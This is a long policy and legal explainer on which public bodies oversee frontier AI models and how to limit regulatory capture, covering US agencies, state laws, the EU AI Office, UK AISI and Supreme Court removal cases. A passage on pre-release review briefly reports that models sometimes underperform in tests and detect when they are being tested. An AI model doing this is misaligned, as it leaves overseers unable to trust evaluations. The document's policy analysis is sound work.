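# Which public bodies should oversee the training and release of large AI models, and how to limit regulatory capture

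## What oversight of an AI model involves and what capture means

A large AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. A developer runs huge amounts of text, code and images through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers inside the program, called its weights. The developer then trains the model further until it answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks roughly as the developer wants. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make nearly all frontier models.

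Governments have reasons not to leave supervision to those companies. The harm a model causes often falls on people who neither built it nor paid for it, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes both problems as market failures. An oversight body is any organisation, public or private, with a recognised role in setting rules for models, testing them, approving them or enforcing the rules. How much such a body can do depends first on when it can examine a model.

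### Where an overseer can step in

Oversight can begin as early as training, when an overseer could ask how much computing power a developer is using, what data goes into the model, and how unfinished versions perform in tests. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is a physical good, which makes it easier for officials to track than software that anyone can copy. An overseer with the legal power could order a company to halt a training run, or it could work through the firms that rent out the chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal that these firms keep records, verify what their customers do, and help enforce the rules.

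Early access to the training data could matter a good deal, because developers can sometimes prevent a dangerous ability, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, by filtering that data. But training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of developers' openness. Computing power is also an imperfect warning sign, because developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it answers a question, and a rule based only on training computation doesn't count this.

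Companies often use a finished model internally before anyone else can use it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and a model may have permission to read private code, change experimental software or launch new training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released product from users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but they have no such evidence of internal use. Kwon and Casper compared 2025 laws and bills from the European Union, California, New York and the US Congress, and found in them no dependable way for a regulator to establish on its own which internal systems exist.

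By contrast, Kwon and Casper note that in other dangerous industries, American nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. An AI overseer with similar access could limit what an internal model can reach, or stop a particular use. Internal use deserves more attention than it gets, because companies use internal models to design the next ones. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use was apparently absent for the most advanced systems.

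Most existing obligations begin at release. At that point, an overseer can read the developer's test results, run its own tests and, if the law allows, refuse permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a regulator could instead demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. A developer can keep the ability to withdraw a model by releasing it in stages or offering it only through an online service. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can copy and modify the model, and nobody can reliably withdraw it.

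A government can review AI models before release without having the power to block them. Under a 2026 US presidential order, the government asks companies for previews of powerful models, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The previews are voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the arrangement gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

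Even a compulsory review would have limits, because models sometimes underperform in tests and increasingly detect when they are being tested. Some faults also appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models.

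That leaves much of the work for after release. An overseer can then collect incident reports, commission new tests and, with enough authority, make a developer close accounts, disable a function or withdraw the model. Compute providers are harder to enlist at this stage because everyday use produces a great many small requests, many of them generated by other programs, whereas training involves a few large, identifiable customers. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, as *Beyond Training* observes. Withdrawing a model becomes disruptive once hospitals, banks and software firms have built services on it.

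These stages are less distinct than they sound. Developers update some models almost weekly, so a review of the version on sale in March may reveal little about the one on sale in May. Ball concludes that rules should apply to the company and cover everything it develops, including models for internal use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly want auditors to examine a company's security, governance and internal use along with its individual models.

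### Who does what

Oversight also divides into six tasks. Setting standards means writing down what makes a model safe or a developer careful. Testing produces evidence about a particular model, and approval is a decision based on that evidence. Monitoring continues after the decision. Investigation means compelling documents and answers when something seems to have gone wrong, and enforcement can mean imposing fines, going to court or ordering a change in conduct.

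One body seldom holds all of these powers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidelines that companies adopt voluntarily, but it cannot investigate or fine them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand documents and bring cases over deceptive or unfair practices. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes this division. A developer that ignores a NIST guideline therefore breaks no NIST rule, but the FTC may still bring a case against it if it misleads its customers.

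The division affects how much companies gain from influencing a body. A company that weakens a general standard benefits itself and its competitors for years, while one that weakens an investigation benefits mainly itself. A body that only tests models is also vulnerable because, without legal powers, it needs the developer's consent to access them.

### What developers know that overseers do not

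Consent matters so much because developers hold most of what an overseer needs, including the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, with a few from collaborations and other sources. The count comes from a hand-picked database, so it shows the general pattern but is not complete. Of 95 notable models that year, developers released 80 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training duration of several of their largest systems. Leading companies also keep internal models more capable than anything they sell, so an overseer who tests only the public products misses the most capable models.

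AI companies also have the computing power. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. No university could repeat such a run to check a company's account of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. It adds that governments increasingly lack data on how much AI computing infrastructure their own countries contain.

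The third shortage is of specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. At that point it had recruited 27 technology specialists but had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* likewise finds federal pay uncompetitive for AI roles. Uncompetitive pay does not always prevent good hires, though. The AI Office hired one specialist from Google, and Ball, who is generally sceptical of government regulators, concedes that the American and British testing institutes had by most accounts hired capable staff.

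Outside auditors face the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues report that auditors usually get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best current practice, an auditor still relies heavily on information the company supplies. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical and organisational means to do that.

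Legal powers to demand documents would narrow the gap between what developers and officials know, although officials have to know that a system exists before they can demand its records. Developers know much more than officials about their models, but they cannot always predict what a new model will do and cannot yet give firm guarantees that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

### Capture, and two other ways oversight can fail

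Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it more strictly: regulation must repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By this definition, a rule that benefits the industry is not enough to show capture, because the rule may be good for everybody or the regulator may have made a mistake.

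On their account, anyone who alleges capture must therefore offer a testable view of what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry tried to cause the move and plausibly succeeded. They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the scheme or replaced it entirely. The distinction matters in practice because people who find any trace of industry influence often immediately call for abolition.

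Claims of regulatory capture can go further than the evidence for them. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney considered its supervision "almost entirely nominal" and expected the commission to move closer to the railroads' view over time. Scholars have cited his letter ever since as a sign of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and is not direct evidence of how the commission behaved.

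Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials who spend years talking with the same engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do, and in a technical field they find it hard not to defer to people who know more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all increase the risk of capture, and names AI as a prime example of an industry with all three. Groups outside the regulated industry could also capture a regulator. Ball expects lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies to press a central AI regulator for rules that shield them from competition.

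Politicians can steer an overseer as well. Some direction from elected leaders is ordinary accountability, because voters choose a government partly for its policies and agencies are expected to follow. It becomes misuse when leaders turn the body against opponents, protect friends or suppress an unwelcome finding. Real cases can be hard to classify. In autumn 2026, staff at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That could be routine coordination, but it could also give political staff influence over test results without a formal order that anyone could challenge.

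Even without industry influence, an overseer could steer the model for its own ends. A regulator that can require further training to remove instructions for making a weapon could use the same power to change the model's answers about an election or a minister. It might not need a legal order, since a hint about a contract or a pending investigation can be enough (American lawyers call this jawboning). A company anxious to keep its licence may comply. A small number of models now reach billions of people, so a slight change to one of them could affect many people.

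Protecting an oversight body against one of these failures can make another more likely. If a legislature takes the body out of the annual budget to limit politicians' influence, the obvious source of money is the developers. Brundage and colleagues treat payment by the audited company as a risk in its own right and call for urgent work on alternatives. A body without political backers also has fewer allies when a company refuses to cooperate, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose information it needs.

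Keeping overseers separate from industry also has drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. These periods reduce the influence of a possible future job, but they also shrink the already small pool of available people who understand the models. Concentrating powers in one strong agency would help it stand up to a rich developer, but would also make it more valuable to lobbyists and more useful to a president. Splitting the powers among several agencies makes each one less valuable to capture, but risks leaving gaps that no agency covers.

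### What different kinds of evidence can show

Deciding which of these dangers to address requires evidence, which was scarce for a long time. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter write that research on capture began with models of how regulators make decisions and only later examined actual influence closely.

Legal analysis can establish what a body may do and who may dismiss its head, but not whether officials will use their powers. Economic theory explains why a regulator might come to favour industry and under what conditions, though its conclusions depend on assumptions about what regulators and firms want. A field experiment, which can change one rule for a randomly chosen group of firms and compare the results with the rest, gives the best evidence of cause, but only for the industry and place studied.

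Histories of other regulators cover decades of events and sometimes uncover documents that reveal intent, but writers tend to pick agencies that failed. Interviews are limited to what insiders noticed or are willing to admit. Polls measure what the public wants, which may differ from what would work. Case reports are the most direct evidence about AI itself, but they are recent, often rely on anonymous sources, and seldom allow a comparison with what a different overseer would have done.

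## Legal analysis: which public bodies have power over AI models today

Congress has not given any US agency general authority to approve or prohibit a frontier model. Federal officials instead rely on laws written for other purposes, such as controlling sensitive exports, preparing industry for war and protecting consumers from fraud. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed these laws in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They concluded that the government would almost certainly need new legislation to create a system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, the training of frontier models and their distribution.

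They did think officials could build parts of it. They saw the most promise in the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers. Officials have since used or threatened to use most of these against AI developers, so some of the survey's estimates can now be compared with events.

| Body | Main legal power | Stage it reaches | Gap |
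|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (export controls) | Require a licence to export chips, software or technology, if necessary by a letter to one company | Hardware before training; foreign access to a model, including by staff | Published software is generally exempt, and it is unsettled whether remote use of a model is an export |
| Commerce Department (Defense Production Act) | Demand information for national defence | Training, security and testing | Produces reports but no veto, and needs periodic renewal by Congress |
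| FTC | Demand documents and testimony; bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly after release | Cannot approve models, and must show deception or harm to consumers |
| Homeland Security's cyber agency | Direct the cyber defences of civilian agencies; exchange threat information with companies | Use and incidents | Cannot order a developer to change or shut down a model |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Protect nuclear weapons secrets; test models by agreement | Testing | Needs the developer's consent to test |
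| War Department and NSA | Choose suppliers, set contract terms, exclude risky suppliers | Government use | No general power over sales to the public |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Review medical devices, including some software | Before a medical product goes on sale | Seldom reaches the general-purpose model underneath |

### Export controls

The Commerce Department has the strongest of these tools. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, in some cases only to certain countries. The list includes advanced chips for China, so export law can affect who can train a frontier model. In November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls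 (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

The regulations define "export" broadly. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, that counts as exporting it to the person's home country. But Bullock and colleagues point out that the regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain without restriction. A developer that posts its weights for public download may therefore escape controls that would apply if it kept them secret, even though it can never take the model back.

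Most licence requirements start with a published rule. BIS can also impose a requirement by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, named after the wording of the regulations. The company needs a licence once BIS has informed it of the requirement.

1. BIS decides that exports of a particular item carry an unacceptable risk. Under the section it used for AI models, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the risk must be that the item will reach military intelligence in one of a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela.
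2. BIS notifies the company. It may publish a notice, but it may also write privately to one firm.
3. The company needs a licence from then on. BIS does not have to propose a rule or invite public comment first.
4. If the company applies for a licence, BIS starts from a presumption of denial.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS changes or withdraws it.

Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, received such letters in 2025, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes.

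In June 2026 Commerce applied the procedure to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how Commerce then exempted "certain trusted partners" for one of the models. At that point the department was acting as a licensing agency does, deciding which customers could use a commercial AI product.

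A letter of this kind binds only the company that receives it. A rival with an equally capable model has no new duty until BIS writes to it as well, and BIS need not publish a safety standard that other developers could use to judge their own models. BIS can therefore act quickly and precisely in an emergency, but a company also has a lot to gain from staying on good terms with the officials who sign the letters, or from persuading them to write to a competitor.

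### Whether the letter was lawful

Lawyers disagree about how far export law extends to AI models, and much depends on what the US Commerce Department is controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The weights fit the framework best because they are the technology itself. But when a company offers a model online, the weights stay on its servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could also try to control the model's dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify.

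A control on all foreign use of the model is the hardest thing to justify. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a question and gets a reply never sees the weights or the source code.

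Commerce can reply that access to a model may give away some of the technology after all, since a foreign laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method known as distillation. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* finds this argument weak, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as an export.

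There were two further problems. The section Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that statute's consultation and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that his bureau had held no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

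The courts did not settle any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore send a similar letter again. Because a letter takes effect at once, a company may have to comply during the months a lawsuit takes, even if a court would eventually strike down the order.

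The government could instead use emergency sanctions law, which covers a wider range of transactions. But that law bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### Demands for information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for purposes of national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on this section, and by late January 2024 the Commerce Department had begun requiring developers to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the scheme.

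Critics argued that Congress had written the Act to increase production and that Biden was using it to restrict an industry. Bullock and colleagues found this argument weak, since safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. They were more troubled that the reports were open-ended. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and a permanent duty to report in peacetime was unusual. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before a court had ruled on the point.

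Other parts of the Act could be used for more than gathering information. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. In theory, officials could reserve advanced chips for developers that meet safety conditions, which would amount to a partial licensing system. Bullock and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The Act could also be used to make developers less careful. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the War Department, warned Anthropic that he might use it to make the company supply its models without the company's limits on military use.

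The Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The last extension before February 2026 set the expiry date at 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Section 705 lapses without renewal, so any new reporting duty depends on what Congress does after that date. Section 708, which does not expire, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to share safety research or jointly slow the growth of training runs, but the government could not force them to join. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would restructure the Act.

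### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's powers are older and better tested. A company acts deceptively if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. This could include advertising safeguards that a model lacks. A company acts unfairly if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits.

Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might use its authority to track developers but would probably not try to license models. The FTC's first major inquiry into safety incidents at frontier developers fits that forecast. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in a probe it began that summer (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) had broken the story in *The FTC demanded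 documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The article said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. A subpoena gives officials a way to see internal records without the company's consent, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

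The FTC has more limited power to act on those records. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead it seeks an order, often by settlement, and can pursue penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders can be severe. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Anthropic has warned that the current inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

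Consumer law is poorly suited to some of the dangers that most worry governments. If a company uses a model only internally, the model has no customers who could be misled. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims may never have dealt with the developer, and the FTC would have to argue that the developer's own conduct was unfair to them. The FTC also generally acts after the harm or misleading claim has occurred, so its enforcement cannot replace a review before release.

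### Security agencies and sector regulators

The War Department's influence comes mainly from being a large customer. Bullock and colleagues rated conditions on federal funding as reasonably likely to serve AI oversight, but they meant conditions that would make developers safer. In January 2026 the department instead imposed a condition that removed limits, when Hegseth ordered that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

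In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the designation went beyond the statute and was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Congress passed the statute to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but only after a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It does not let him stop other agencies from using the supplier, or make defence contractors cut all ties with it.

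The department had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to treat a supplier's restrictions as a risk to military operations, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The department can currently exclude a developer from some government business because of how the developer limits its model, but neither statute lets the department decide what the developer sells to the public.

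The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks. It is well placed to judge whether a model can break into computers, but its legal mandate does not include regulating commercial AI. The Energy Department is in a similar position. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff can recognise dangerous answers that ordinary testers would miss. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosing secret nuclear weapons data, and this ban might in principle cover data that a model reveals. Bullock and colleagues thought officials were somewhat unlikely to use the Act to oversee AI without new legislation.

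The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, can order civilian federal agencies to fix weaknesses in their systems, but it depends mostly on cooperation from private companies. A federal law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but a stopgap measure extended that protection only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*), which suggests that the department does not clearly have this power now.

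Sector regulators have approval powers over products, but not over the models used in them. The FDA can require evidence before a company sells software for diagnosing disease, because the law treats such software as a medical device. Whether a product is a device depends largely on what the company sells it for. A hospital product built on a frontier model may therefore need FDA review, while the same model in a general chatbot usually does not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Financial and transport regulators face much the same limit.

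### State laws

Some states have passed laws specifically about frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, but neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services can block a release.

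New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a bill on frontier models, SB 315.

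California and New York have given enforcement to their attorneys general, who handle many kinds of cases and do not depend on AI companies for their work. That should make them harder for the industry to capture than a small specialist agency. But they have few staff who understand frontier models, and elected attorneys general have political reasons to pursue or avoid a famous company.

Federal pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law, is the main threat to these statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court victory or an Act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, one possible source of federal rules, was still awaiting a committee vote in August 2026 (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment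 language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-November the law firm WilmerHale was still advising AI companies to check their voluntary federal commitments against their state obligations, and to review their exposure in states with new attorneys general (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

### The European Union and Britain

The EU has gone further than any American government in giving one body legal powers over frontier models. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

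The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code or to the model through the developer's online interface. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the enforcement powers began a year later.

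A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. This gives experts outside the Commission a formal way to raise a problem, though the Commission decides how to respond.

The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. Developers may show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the discretion the code leaves to companies, together with industry's part in writing technical standards, could weaken the rules. They also write that the AI Office supervises the models while national authorities supervise many of the products built on them, and that an AI agent acting across several services may not fall clearly under either.

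EU lawmakers amended the Act in June 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models. Staffing may constrain the AI Office more than the amendment does. The office has had trouble recruiting senior technical staff, and it needs their expertise to make good use of its right to inspect source code.

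The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 inside what is now its science and technology ministry. The institute has capable staff but no statutory powers. It cannot demand a model, compel a company to answer questions, fine anyone or delay a release. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release, and can in principle refuse or set conditions.

Companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them. But because UK AISI cannot punish companies, it has to keep the goodwill of those it examines, and a harsh public report could put its next test at risk.

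UK AISI's access may also depend on US government decisions, since most of the developers are American. The US government has drawn up a framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it by mid-October 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and lists as an open question whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models, and no British law would help it regain that access.

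## Legal analysis: how far an overseer can be independent of the government

The president can now dismiss the head of every US federal body described so far for any reason. This was always true of most of them, but it has been true of the FTC only since June 2026. Until then, Congress could give the leaders of some agencies for-cause removal protection, which allowed the president to dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. A new AI regulator would need another source of independence.

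### How commissions became independent

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners serving seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A new president therefore had to work with a predecessor's commissioners. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his economic programme, without alleging any of these grounds. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

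The Supreme Court ruled for Humphrey's estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC made rules somewhat like a legislature and decided cases somewhat like a court, and so had no executive power for the president to control. Congress later created dozens of agencies with the same structure.

The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch made two points in his concurring opinion that matter for capture. First, custom protected some agencies as much as law did. The statute for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, contains no removal protection, yet presidents generally behaved as if it did. Second, a commissioner who was protected from removal by the president could still be close to industry. Humphrey, for example, was a former congressman with ties to timber companies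 that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

### What the Court changed in 2026

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

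Chief Justice John Roberts started from the clause of the Constitution that gives the executive power to a single president. The president needs other officers to help carry out the laws and, in Roberts's view, can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in its own proceedings and sues companies in court, and the majority considered all of this executive power. An AI agency that licensed models, fined developers or ordered a model's withdrawal would use the same kinds of power, so Congress almost certainly could not protect its leaders from dismissal.

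The majority also doubted that protected agencies had ever been free of politics. It argued that commissioners who need not fear the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, and supported this by quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and was one of the three dissenters.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress had given these agencies broad powers on the understanding that no president would fully control them. She added that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A limit on how many members may come from one party does little if the president can fire everyone from the other party, and the FTC's recent history supports her point.

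Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. A business that has fallen out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but perhaps not a series of actions by several agencies under the same direction. Large AI developers face this risk because they deal with the Commerce Department, the War Department and the FTC at once. He also argued that power given to an agency is hard to take back. Congress can grant it by a simple majority, but the president can veto a bill that withdraws it, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Legislators who give an AI agency the power to block models should therefore expect later presidents to keep that power.

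### Questions left open

The Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect officials below the top level from dismissal. At an AI testing centre, protecting these officials could matter more than protecting the director, because the scientists who run the tests write the findings that a politician might want to change. Their protection was already weakening, as Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands of additional federal posts into a category with less protection from dismissal.

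The ruling may also leave room for bodies that only investigate and report. The Court repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and gathering information to help Congress legislate, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. A body that tested frontier models and reported to Congress might keep its independence, as long as it left rules, fines and lawsuits to others. It is uncertain how far such a body could go in forcing developers to hand over their models.

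It is also unclear what happens to past decisions by protected agencies. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to challenge some of them in court.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump immediately remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He had accused her of mortgage fraud. The majority held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It did not decide whether the accusation was true, and the president may try again to remove her using a proper procedure.

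The majority also relied on history in holding that protecting the Federal Reserve's governors is constitutional. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private shareholders chose all or most of their directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin a bank's credit. In the majority's view, the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

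Kagan had disputed this distinction a year earlier, when the Court drew it in an order about two other agencies. The Court called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". She replied that the Fed's independence had the same constitutional basis as that of the other two agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

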